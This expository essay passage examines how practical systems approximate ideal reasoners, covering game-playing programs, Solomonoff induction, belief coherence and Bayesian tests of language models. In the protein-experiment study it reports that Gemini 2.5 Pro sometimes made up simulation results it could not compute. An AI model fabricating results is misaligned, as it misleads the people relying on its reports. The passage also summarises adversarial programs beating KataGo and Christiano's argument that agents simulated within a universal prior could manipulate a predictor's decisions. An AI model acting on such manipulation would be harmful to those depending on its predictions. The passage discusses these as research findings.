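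In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) show the gap in games that computers can solve. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, the program chose a best move 78.5% of the time in games against itself, but only 59% of the time in 56 positions reached by random moves. It made mistakes in all 60 of its games. This standard is stricter than Haque and colleagues' because the Connect Four solver prefers faster wins, but the program also turned winning positions into draws or losses.

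The researchers then added the solver's answers to the training. On a 10×11 Chomp board, the new program found a winning move in only 29 out of 35 random positions. Yet it played 60 games against itself without a mistake, so anyone who watched only those games might have concluded that it played perfectly.

Testing against a single opponent can mislead in the same way. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network built from hand-written rules to win the chess endgame of king and rook against king. It won from 62% of positions against one computer defender. A different defender might draw from some of those positions, so the share the network could win against every defence may be lower.

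Checking a known perfect strategy against every defence takes a huge amount of computation. The strategy needs only one move for each of its turns, but it must cover every reply the opponent could make. In Shannon's 40-move game with 30 choices per turn, that leaves 30^40 lines of play to check, or about 10^59.

Some games have a simple rule for perfect play. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, writing the pile sizes in binary shows who is winning, and Shannon mentions a machine that already played it perfectly. In Chomp on a square board, the first player wins by removing everything except the top row and left column, then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. In the sample games that Kong and colleagues report on square boards, the ordinary AlphaZero-style program always found a winning move when it had one. On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, where nobody knows such a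 simple rule, it did so only 61% and 47% of the time. So perfect play doesn't always require brute force and, as with ciphers, this depends on whether the problem has a structure that a limited reasoner can find.

### Whether more search restores the guarantee

Enough search would in principle restore the guarantee, because the game tree is finite and a search that keeps returning to every move will eventually cover all of it. But programs like Leela and KataGo search selectively, and the network's errors affect which lines they examine. They also rate a move by averaging the results of the lines tried after it, so one decisive reply can take a long time to outweigh many harmless ones.

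Haque and colleagues describe a four-piece position where the network ranked a drawing move above two winning ones. The search kept choosing the draw until about 12,000 simulations. In another position, the network alone ranked the winning move first, but adding a search of up to 1,600 simulations switched the choice to a draw. The search settled on the win only at 2,700 simulations. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a harder puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela missed after searching 60 million positions, 92.5% of which followed a different first move. The correct line starts with sacrifices that look bad until the whole checkmating sequence has been calculated.

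When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo much more search than it normally gets, their attacker's win rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so the trend is uncertain. If each further tenfold increase lowered the win rate by another ten points, the attacker would still win about 42% of games at ten billion visits, when KataGo would need about six weeks per move. More search worked much better against the separately trained attacker in the table, whose win rate dropped from 81% to 4% with eight times as many visits. But another attacker won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 visits, so success against one attacker is weak evidence of success against another.

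Even long analysis of a small board leaves some doubt. KataGo's published opening books for 9×9 Go contain a huge number of analysed positions. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), the main drawn lines have stayed stable since the 2024 version, but the evaluations of some other variations have changed a lot.

Proof is more reliable than a large number of search visits, and it can be limited to part of the board. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines 83 problems on the full 19×19 board, each about whether a particular group can survive. The solver works out during its search which part of the board can affect the answer and ignores the rest. Its exact answers can be used to check programs like KataGo, but only on whether those groups survive.

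## Guaranteed learning in prediction

A low average loss did not protect KataGo from an opponent who steered games towards rare positions. Predictors have the same weakness, and for them theorists can calculate its size. Solomonoff induction learns to predict any random process that a computer could simulate. A practical approximation can match it closely on average and still predict one particular process very badly.

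### Solomonoff's theorem for random sources

The source is whatever produces the data, such as a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75. Nobody can foresee the coin's tosses, so a predictor's error is the gap between the probability it assigns to heads and 0.75.

Up to a constant factor, the universal prior is a weighted average of all computable sources:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

Here ν(x) is the probability that the source ν produces data beginning with x. The weight w(ν) is at least 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that generates data with ν's probabilities.

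Let μ be the true source. It is one of the terms in the sum, so ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for every string x, and the base-2 logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) never exceeds K(μ). The average of this logarithm over data from μ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D(μ‖ξ). It is the number of extra bits that someone who relied on ξ would need to encode the data, compared with someone who knew the source. The divergence splits into one term for each prediction, and a standard inequality limits the squared error of each prediction to 0.69 times its term. Adding these up gives Solomonoff's theorem:

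S(μ, ξ) ≤ 0.69 · K(μ)

S(μ, ξ) is the expected squared error in the probabilities of all the symbols, summed over an infinite sequence. If there are only two symbols, counting just the error in the probability of heads halves the upper limit to the 0.35 · K(μ) given earlier.

For a coin with a K of 20 bits, the squared errors in the probability of heads therefore total at most about 7. The predictor's typical error can be 0.1 or more on at most about 700 tosses, even if the tosses never end. The corresponding result for deterministic sources is the limit of K mistakes on the output of a cipher.

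### How much worse an approximation can be on one source

Suppose a practical predictor disagrees with the ideal only slightly, on average over data drawn from the universal prior. The true source μ makes up at least 2^(−K) of that prior. If d(ν) is the total disagreement on data from the source ν, then

2^(−K) · d(μ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · d(ν), and so d(μ) ≤ 2^K × the average disagreement

For a source of 20 bits, the factor 2^K is about a million, so an average disagreement of 0.001 allows a disagreement of about 1,000 on this source. The ideal's total error on it is at most 14 (counting both symbols).

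This simple argument agrees with a theorem by Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. They measure how far a predictor ρ is from the ideal by η = D(ξ‖ρ), the number of extra bits ρ needs to encode data drawn from the prior. This is also the amount by which ρ's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss when someone trains it on such data. They prove that

S(μ, ρ) ≤ 1.10 · (K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ))

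The first term accounts for the ideal reasoner's own error, and the second for the error added by approximation. With K = 20 and η = 0.001, the limit is about 1,170.

Li and Teng show that the factor of 2^K can't be removed by a better proof. They take a source that always produces the same sequence, and an initial stretch of that sequence whose prior probability is about 2^(−K). They then build a predictor that matches the ideal one except on the N bits of the sequence after this stretch, which it predicts by tossing a fair coin.

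For K = 20, only about one sequence in a million drawn from the prior begins with this stretch. Each altered prediction adds at most one bit of loss when it comes up, so altering about 1,000 of them adds at most 0.001 to η. But data from this source always begin with the stretch, so the predictor makes all 1,000 bad predictions. Each contributes a squared error of one half, totalling about 500. Li and Teng prove that this can happen for infinitely many sources, however small η is.

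Their predictor is designed to behave badly, and the theorem does not imply that trained networks behave like it. But a training process that measures only average loss would put little pressure on a network to correct the fault, because correcting it would save at most a thousandth of a bit.

### Why the average holds up

The average over sources is much more robust. Li and Teng show that if sources come up as often as their weights in the prior, the approximation's average error equals the ideal's average error plus the average disagreement between the two. The average disagreement is at most 0.69 · η. In the example, the bad source adds an error of 500 about once in a million sources, which raises the average by only 0.0005. Someone who tested the predictor on a broad sample of sources would probably not notice this error.

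Practical tests seldom draw sources from the training distribution, so Li and Teng also consider a different mixture of sources. Suppose no source is more than C times as common in the test as in training. Compared with an ideal predictor that knew the test mixture from the start, the extra error is at most

0.69 · (√(log₂ C) + √(C · η))²

If a family of tasks makes up a thousandth of the training data and all of the test, C is 1,000. With η = 0.001, the extra error over a whole sequence is at most about 12. Raising the family's share of the training data to a tenth lowers this limit to about 2.6, if η stays the same. Li and Teng use this to explain why adding synthetic examples of rare but important tasks should help. The limit depends on the family's total share of the data, so it can be low even for a very rare task if the task belongs to a common family.

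This remedy requires someone to know which families matter. Li and Teng suggest another remedy that does not require this knowledge. It raises each sequence's loss to a power p before averaging, so that rare, very large losses count for more. With p = 2, the factor 2^K becomes roughly 2^(K/2), which for a source of 20 bits is about 1,000 instead of a million. But the limit also gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

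### Training a network to be a universal predictor

These theorems are relevant to practice because a network can be trained towards the ideal, using a method that Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated sequences by running random programs on a universal computer, with limits on program length and running time, and trained neural networks to predict the next symbol. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss on such data is the weighted average of all these programs. Without the limits, it would be Solomonoff induction. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and it adapts to each new sequence only through the symbols it has read so far, much as the ideal drops programs that the data contradict. Relaxing the limits while enlarging the network and its training set would, in principle, bring it ever closer to the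 ideal. Li and Teng say that these trained predictors have achieved strong results, and suggest that their own average-case theorem may help to explain them.

A real network also learns from only a finite number of training sequences, which can make the expected value of η infinite. Li and Teng give the example of a learner that must choose between two theories of a fair coin, one on which it always lands tails and one on which it lands heads with probability 1/4. If all m training tosses are tails, the learner chooses the first theory and gives heads a probability of zero. The chance of this is only 2^(−m), but encoding a head then takes infinitely many extra bits, so the expected value of η is infinite for every m.

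Squared error avoids the problem because it can't exceed 2 on a single prediction. Li and Teng prove that the expected disagreement with the ideal is at most the sum of three parts: the error of the best predictor the network could represent, the error from imperfect training, and a sampling error that shrinks exponentially as m grows.

The exponential rate is a weak guarantee because, in the proof, it depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible training sequence. Among sequences of 100 bits, the rarest has a probability of at most 2^(−100), so the bound isn't useful until m is around 10^60. Networks may need far less data, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, which they then checked and revised themselves.

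### No computable predictor learns every source

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 how to construct, for any computable predictor, a sequence that it fails to learn. Each bit in the sequence is the one to which the predictor gave the lower probability. A computer that can run the predictor can also produce this sequence, but the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so its total error is infinite. Solomonoff induction learns the sequence, because a program of finite length prints it.

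Together with Li and Teng's theorem, this means that η is infinite for every computable predictor over an infinite sequence. If η were finite, the predictor's total error would be finite on every computable source, including Putnam's. For sequences of a fixed length, η can be as small as we like, because a large enough table can list the ideal's predictions to any accuracy. But the η of any one computable predictor grows without limit as the sequences get longer. So guaranteed learning carries over only for a limited time or a limited class of sources.

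People who recommend the universal prior as a standard of rational belief usually answer two objections in ways that conflict. The first objection is that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal computer. They reply that the choice stops mattering as evidence accumulates, because any two universal priors give every string the same probability to within a constant factor, and a classic theorem then ensures that their predictions almost surely converge. The second objection is that nobody can compute the prior, and they reply that we can use a computable approximation. But computable approximations need not converge with one another, so anyone who uses one can no longer rely on convergence to answer the first objection.

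Two predictors can disagree more as they see more of the same data. Let p be any computable predictor, and let D be a sequence in which p gives each correct bit a probability of at most one half. Let q be a second predictor that initially gives equal probability to p's predictions and to the hypothesis that the data will follow D exactly. If the data do follow D, then after ten bits p has given them a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. By then q gives D a probability of at least 99.9%, and it soon predicts each bit with near certainty, while p still gives each correct bit a probability of at most one half.

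Allowing only approximations that agree about which sequences are possible would force them all to rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and the universal prior was attractive because it rules out none. Another reply is that a reasoner can believe the uncomputable prior and use approximations only to work out and report what it believes. This requires a physical machine to hold beliefs that no machine can compute, and it is unclear what would make those its beliefs.

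The dilemma shows only that agreement isn't guaranteed. Two sensible approximations may well agree on all the data they ever receive. Putnam's sequence also takes a lot of computation to produce, because each bit requires running the predictor that the sequence defeats. Secure pseudorandom generators are a more serious obstacle in practice, because they need far less computation than the predictors they defeat.

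Li and Teng's results show that, over a fixed length, the choice of universal computer also matters more for an approximation than for the ideal. If switching computers changes program lengths by at most c bits, a predictor trained under one prior and tested under the other has an added error of order c + 4^c · η. The ideal predictor has only the first term. When c = 10, the second term is about a million times η.

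### Whether language models approximate the ideal

Nobody trains language models on the output of random programs, so it is disputed whether they approximate Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues regard pretraining as a resource-bounded form of universal compression. They suggest that collecting data from as many interesting sources as possible may compensate for the arbitrary choice of universal computer. They call the arguments for taking this approach all the way to superintelligence incomplete and inconclusive, and note that current models struggle with continual learning and very long contexts.

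Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) take the opposing view in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Their main argument is that a model that minimises its prediction loss, with no limits on what it can represent, reproduces the distribution of its training data. The training objective does not list programs or give shorter ones more weight, so any preference the model has for simple explanations must come from the data or the network's architecture.

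This argument is correct, but it doesn't settle the main question, which is what networks with current architectures learn from ordinary text. When the training data come from random programs, as in Grau-Moya and colleagues' method, reproducing their distribution means weighting programs by length. Zenil and colleagues recognise this, and they also grant that a network could learn a procedure like Solomonoff's from other data.

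Zenil and colleagues also discuss a stronger claim, made by Wan and Mei in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, that minimising the loss approximates the universal prior. Wan and Mei turn a language model into a family of programs. Arithmetic coding uses the model's predictions to compress a text, and the compressed text, the model and a decoder together form a program that prints the original. The total weight of these programs is a lower limit on the weight the universal prior gives the text, because that weight is the sum over all programs that print it. Better predictions make the programs shorter, which increases their weight and raises the limit.

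Zenil and colleagues point out that a rising lower limit need not come close to the true value. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator is an extreme case. A fast model can't noticeably compress the million bits in the earlier example, so its programs have a weight of around 2^(−1,000,000) instead of 2^(−1,128). Wan and Mei's later version explicitly assumes that the two weights are close. This assumption may be reasonable for ordinary text, but the construction doesn't prove it.

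### Testing language models on simple sequences

Zenil and colleagues also measured how 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. For comparison, they defined a class of 177,591 simple programs. These repeat one digit, repeat a short pattern, or calculate each digit from the last one or two. Each program's weight halves with every extra bit of length, so the shortest has about 117,000 times the weight of the longest. The weighted average of these programs is a small, computable analogue of Solomonoff induction.

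The main test compares each model with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a simple method that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far and ignores the order. A mixture that gives this code a tenth of its weight assigns every sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the code does, so it is never more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits behind. After 24 digits of its worst sequence, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. A deficit of 36.5 bits means that the model gave the sequence a probability about 100 billion times lower than the code did.

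The researchers followed some models to 256 digits. The three smallest deficits levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, as they would for a mixture that gave the code a weight between about 2^(−7) and 2^(−13). The deficits of three other models kept growing.

Solomonoff induction itself would not have to meet the 3.32-bit threshold. The universal prior gives the simple code a weight that depends on the length of its program. If that program took 50 bits, Solomonoff induction could fall 50 bits behind the code, which is further than the median model fell. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy a weaker version of the guarantee. The three models that kept falling behind are better evidence for their view, although Solomonoff induction's deficit could also grow for a while before reaching its limit.

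The researchers also tested whether a model's predictions could be any weighted average of the 177,591 programs. They rejected this in 80 of 91 comparisons. But Solomonoff induction would fail this test too, because it also gives some weight to sequences that none of these programs produces.

How the digits were presented also affected the results. The researchers considered only the probabilities that a model gave to the three digits, which for one model discarded up to 83% of the total. They also measured whether a model's losses rose with program length as the weighted average's do, on a scale where 0 matches that average and 1 matches the simple code. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family seemed to score closer to the average, going from 1.42 to 0.08, while larger models in the gemma-4 family scored further from it. When the researchers put a space after each digit, most of the Qwen trend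 disappeared and one gemma score went from 2.47 to −1.74. They concluded that they had not established an effect of scale.

A separate experiment gives some support to their view that searching through explicit programs helps. Each method saw the first 16 bits of a sequence and predicted the next 64. A small transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54% right. An average of matching programs got 65% right when it gave shorter programs more weight, and 75% when it weighted them all equally. The benefit in this test therefore came from having the right programs available, and the preference for short ones, which is the distinctive feature of Solomonoff's prior, made the predictions worse.

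Solomonoff induction may also be the wrong ideal for these comparisons. As Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, it predicts a single sequence from scratch, whereas a language model first learns from a large collection of separate texts. Joining the texts into one sequence is a poor way around this, because their order can add information that the collection doesn't contain, for instance if someone has sorted them.

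Young's alternative starts with weights on all universal computers, each of which has its own universal prior, and uses the training texts to update those weights. He proves that the result is equivalent to ordinary Solomonoff induction on some universal computer. Compared with the process that generated the texts, its total extra error is limited by the complexity of that process under the starting weights, so the average extra error per text shrinks towards zero as the collection grows. In this picture, training amounts to choosing the universal computer. A language model trained on much of the internet should then behave like an ideal reasoner given the same text, and there is no particular reason to expect that reasoner to share the weights of a small class of digit programs.

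### Hypotheses that contain agents

All these results assume that the ideal is worth approximating. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued in 2016 that the universal prior might have a dangerous flaw. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings could evolve in some of those universes. These beings might work out that someone in another universe relies on the universal prior for important decisions. They could then make an easily specified part of their own universe output data that matches what this person has seen so far. Once the person trusted the predictions, the beings could change the output to influence a decision.

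Such a program competes with the correct explanation of the data, which must describe our universe and also specify the sensor's location in it. Specifying that location might take many bits. The manipulators can choose a place in their universe that is easy to specify, and they can concentrate on the data streams that matter most. Christiano worries that their programs could therefore outweigh the correct one.

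Solomonoff's theorem limits the number of errors they could cause. If their programs together had 1,000 times the weight of the honest one, the halving argument used for ciphers implies that they could outvote it on a wrong prediction at most about ten times. But the theorem doesn't limit how much harm each error does, and one wrong prediction at the right moment might be enough.

Sceptics reply that this doesn't matter for practical predictors, because none has time to simulate a universe until a civilisation appears in it, so a limit on running time would exclude these hypotheses. This is a strong reply to the argument in its original form, since the manipulators depend on the ideal's unlimited computing power. But such a limit would still allow some hypotheses that predict well until an important moment and then fail. Li and Teng's perverse predictor behaves similarly without containing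 any agents. It matches the ideal almost everywhere and goes wrong only after one rare beginning.

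## Coherent degrees of belief

An ideal of coherence is a gambler whose betting odds on mathematical propositions never contradict one another. Degrees of belief are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability. These require that no degree of belief is below 0, that every logical truth gets 1, and that the degree of belief that either of two incompatible statements is true equals the sum of the degrees of belief in each. The degrees of belief in a statement and its negation must therefore add up to 1.

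No computable reasoner can meet this standard for all of mathematics, because it would have to be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved. People and machines are at best partly coherent. Philosophers have proved that partial coherence can give a reasoner some of the benefit of full coherence, but only if the reasoner approaches coherence in the right way.

### What coherence guarantees

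Suppose someone has a degree of belief of 0.6 in A and also 0.6 in not-A. She then regards 60p as a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if A is true, and for a bet that pays £1 if A is false. If a bookmaker sells her both bets, she pays £1.20, gets back £1, and loses 20p whether or not A is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Book Arguments*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability". Ramsey mentioned it only in passing, so philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show.

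A coherent bettor cannot lose money in every case on a set of bets at her own fair prices. By her own probabilities, each bet has an expected profit of zero, so the whole set does too. If the set lost money in every case, its expected profit would be negative, not zero.

The second benefit is accuracy. We can measure it by giving each belief a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth value, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A reasoner who believes both A and not-A to degree 0.6 gets a total penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever is true. The table compares these beliefs with some alternatives.

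| Belief in A, in not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false | Guaranteed loss on two £1 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 20p |
| 0.55, 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 10p |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 | none |

Moving from degrees of belief of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation to 0.5 in each lowers the penalty whether or not the claim is true. Bruno de Finetti proved that, when the penalty is squared error, every incoherent set of beliefs has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every case. James Joyce extended this result to many other penalties in 1998. No alternative to a coherent set is more accurate in every case.

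A diagram with the belief in A on one axis and the belief in not-A on the other shows why. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent beliefs lie on the straight line between them. The nearest point on that line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to each end by 0.02, the square of the distance moved.

### Which steps towards coherence help

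Beliefs of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in not-A are coherent, but someone who moves to them from 0.6 in each roughly triples her penalty for inaccuracy if A is false. The only coherent beliefs guaranteed to be more accurate than her original ones, whether or not A is true, assign A a probability between about 0.490 and 0.510. The accuracy theorem therefore doesn't justify moving to 0.9, though her evidence might.

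A smaller step in the right direction does help. Moving halfway, to 0.55 and 0.55, gains three quarters of the available improvement in accuracy and halves the guaranteed loss. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel showed in 2018 that incoherent reasoners can always get both benefits at once. Earlier work had linked greater coherence to each benefit separately, but had not shown whether a single way of approaching coherence would bring both.

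The two benefits go together on a straight line. Let b be the incoherent beliefs, let c be coherent beliefs that are more accurate whatever is true, and let b(t) = (1 − t)·b + t·c be the beliefs a fraction t of the way from b to c. Squared error is convex, which means that the penalty of a mixture is never more than the same mixture of the penalties. So in every case

penalty of b(t) ≤ (1 − t) · penalty of b + t · penalty of c < penalty of b

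If each bet has a fixed limit, the largest loss a bookmaker can guarantee is also convex, and it is zero at c. So at b(t) it is at most (1 − t) times its value at b. Every step along this line therefore improves accuracy and reduces the guaranteed loss.

Staffel develops this into a general account in *Unsettled Thoughts*. She argues that less irrational beliefs are generally more accurate and better at guiding action, and that several measures of distance from the ideal track these benefits. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, restates her result as the claim that some way of nudging incoherent beliefs towards coherence is guaranteed to help, and argues that Staffel's strategy needs adjusting. The guarantee may not hold for every such change. The theorem also compares a reasoner only with a slightly improved version of herself, so it doesn't show that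 the more coherent of two people has the more accurate beliefs.

For example, suppose a forecaster makes separate quick estimates of 0.7 for rain and 0.35 for no rain, and it rains on 70% of the days when she does so. Her penalty averages about 0.42. Someone who knows nothing about the weather and always says 0.5 and 0.5 is coherent, but his penalty is always 0.50. The forecaster could correct her estimates to 0.675 and 0.325, but this would lower her penalty by only 0.00125. She would probably improve more by using the effort to look at the sky. *Accuracy and Coherence* argues more generally that reasoners with limited resources must often balance coherence against accuracy. A good balance may involve a real risk of incoherence, so finding in an experiment that people are incoherent doesn't by itself show that they are irrational.

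Incoherence also makes it unclear how to learn. Under the standard rule, conditionalisation, the new belief in A after learning E should be the old belief in "A and E" divided by the old belief in E. Suppose someone has a belief of 0.5 in E, 0.3 in "A and E" and 0.3 in "not-A and E". By this rule, her new belief should be 0.6 in both A and not-A. If she instead divides by the sum of her beliefs in "A and E" and "not-A and E", she gets 0.5 for each. A coherent reasoner would get the same answer both ways. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that the standard rule is undefined for incoherent starting beliefs. They extend one of the main betting arguments for conditionalisation to find a property that updating plans should have whether or not the reasoner starts out coherent.

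### When some beliefs cannot change

The straight-line argument assumes that the reasoner can adjust all her beliefs together. If she can't, she may face a problem that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). When one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse. For example, an ideal market has competition and makes polluters pay for the damage they do. If a government can't charge polluters, breaking up a polluting monopoly may do harm, because competing firms would produce more and pollute more.

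The same thing can happen to beliefs. Let A be "tomorrow's temperature will exceed 0 °C" and B be "tomorrow's temperature will exceed 32 °F". These mean the same, so a coherent reasoner believes them equally. Suppose someone believes A and not-A to degree 0.6 each and can't change those beliefs, but believes B and not-B to degree 0.5 each. She does better to leave B and not-B at 0.5 than to follow the rule that equivalent statements deserve equal belief. Following it would mean raising both to 0.6, which would increase her total penalty from 1.02 to 1.04 whatever the weather. If she accepts one £1 bet on each of the four statements, it would also double her guaranteed loss from 20p to 40p.

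This is consistent with De Bona and Staffel's result, because the helpful step they describe would have changed the stuck beliefs. But engineers who approximate an ideal often can't change everything at once. If their method fixes some kinds of incoherence and leaves others, no theorem guarantees an improvement.

### Whether approximate inference is any easier

Some psychologists model human thought as Bayesian inference. Critics object that exact Bayesian inference is intractable, meaning that in the worst case the time every known method takes grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A common reply is that the brain only approximates Bayesian inference. In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij pointed out that this reply often fails to answer the objection, because computer scientists have proved that approximating the answer can be as intractable as calculating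 it exactly.

A game with a lamp shows how this can happen. A logic puzzle has n switches, and it is easy to check whether a given setting solves it. A friend tosses a coin out of sight. If it lands heads, she sets the switches at random and lights the lamp if the setting is a solution. If it lands tails, she tosses n + 7 more coins and lights the lamp only if all of them land heads. If you see the lamp light up, how strongly should you believe that the first coin landed heads?

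If the puzzle has no solution, the answer is 0. If it has at least one, the lamp lights with a probability of at least 2^(−n) after heads, but only 2^(−n−7) after tails. The lamp is then at least 128 times as likely to light after heads as after tails, so the answer is more than 0.99. A belief within 0.4 of the right answer would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. Unless P = NP, no fast method can do this for all such puzzles, so none can even roughly approximate the right belief in all such games.

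One reply is that the lamp hardly ever lights, only about once in 2.5 × 10^30 games with 100 switches and a single solution. Simulation works well when the evidence is less surprising. If the evidence appears in 1% of simulated games, then 100,000 simulations give about 1,000 relevant games, and the proportion of heads among them will typically be within about 0.016 of the right answer.

Another reply is that good decisions may need little precision. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that people may often do well by basing a choice on very few samples from the correct beliefs. If the correct degree of belief in the better-supported of two hypotheses is 0.7, the ideal reasoner picks that hypothesis and is right 70% of the time. Someone who picks according to a single sample is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). But in the lamp game, even one sample from the correct beliefs would almost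 settle whether the puzzle has a solution, so drawing that sample must be hard too.

Kwisthout and colleagues accept that approximation is feasible for restricted kinds of problem, but they object that modellers who appeal to it seldom state the restrictions. I think they are right, and both replies support them, since each works only when sampling is feasible.

### Early tests of language models

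Several researchers have suggested that a language model implicitly does Bayesian inference when it learns from examples in its prompt. One test of this uses the martingale property, which requires that a reasoner's current belief equal the average of the beliefs she expects to have later. For example, a doctor might have a belief of 0.3 that a patient is ill. She gives a test a 0.4 probability of coming out positive, which would raise her belief to 0.6, and a 0.6 probability of coming out negative, which would lower it to 0.1. The average is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, which equals her current belief. If she expected her belief to rise on average, she should have raised it already.

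Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to models including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model saw data such as 50 coin tosses and then generated further tosses. The generated tosses contain no new information, so on average they should not change the model's predictions. When the models generated 25 tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When they generated 100, more fell outside it. With data from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

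Falck and colleagues concluded that this kind of learning is not Bayesian. They recognised that long sequences are a harsh test of any approximation. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. They therefore kept the sequences short and looked for failures too large to be explained by the accumulation of small errors.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice questions by asking small models the same question repeatedly. The models' probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. On a set of common-sense questions, however, Llama 3.1 8B got 78% right when asked directly and only 50% when the researchers used its settled probabilities. Starting the sequence with five of the model's ordinary answers reduced the drift and restored the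 accuracy to 78%, but increased the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.13 to 0.20. Additional training to reduce the drift, combined with the five starting answers, lowered this gap to 0.07. Kim and colleagues point out that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't ensure that a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Whether models update by the right amount

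Bayes' theorem also specifies how far a belief should move. The change in the log odds between two hypotheses should equal the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared these two quantities in 6,460 cases, calculating both from each language model's own probabilities. In one case, the evidence was the remark "I prefer reading social observers", and the two hypotheses were that the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen and that it was Shakespeare.

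The correlation between the actual and the correct changes rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen model with 15 billion parameters. But all the models' beliefs changed too little. The Qwen model's changed by about 0.48 units for every unit required, and most other models' changed by less. The study covered only pretrained models with no further training, and none larger than the Qwen model.

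Later studies disagree about the direction of the error. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) examined how models' opinions changed while they reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, moral disputes and academic papers. Another model rated the strength of each opinion. In 51 of 54 setups, a model that initially leaned towards a claim tended to move further towards it. On the forecasting questions, setups with more predictable changes were also less accurate. Prompts that asked for critical thinking reduced the average predictability score only from 0.075 to 0.072.

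*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. In searches for the best biochemical candidate, reasoning models replaced most of their initial beliefs as soon as the first data arrived. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models changed their beliefs less as the games went on, and that their updates became less Bayesian. These results may be compatible, because the models in He and colleagues' study mostly had only their own arguments to consider, while the biochemical models received new data. But if a model updates too much on some tasks and too little on others, no single correction will make it Bayesian.

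### Calculating the answer

Models do much better when they can work out the calculation explicitly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of real events. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, more than half of the 30 sets of answers were incoherent for almost every combination of model and axiom. When they asked them in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. So even if a model is coherent within each conversation, a bookmaker who bets across conversations can still make a sure profit.

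The researchers then invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave the models all the relevant probabilities. A model had to choose experiments and update its beliefs about which protein it was testing. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian calculation. With reasoning, the modern models calculated the probabilities almost exactly, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian calculation at finding the right protein.

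In a harder version, no simple formula gave the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but when it couldn't run one, it sometimes made up results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities. This is consistent with the lamp game, because a problem with no simple formula can still be easy to simulate.

Models can also learn to imitate a Bayesian. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Gemma 2 9B on a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers, five times in a row. One version was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and the other on the users' true choices. The first agreed with the Bayesian 84% of the time and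 the second 69%, while the model without this training did little better than chance. Training on the Bayesian's recommendations, including its mistakes, therefore worked better than training on the right answers, perhaps because the recommendations reflect what the evidence so far can support.

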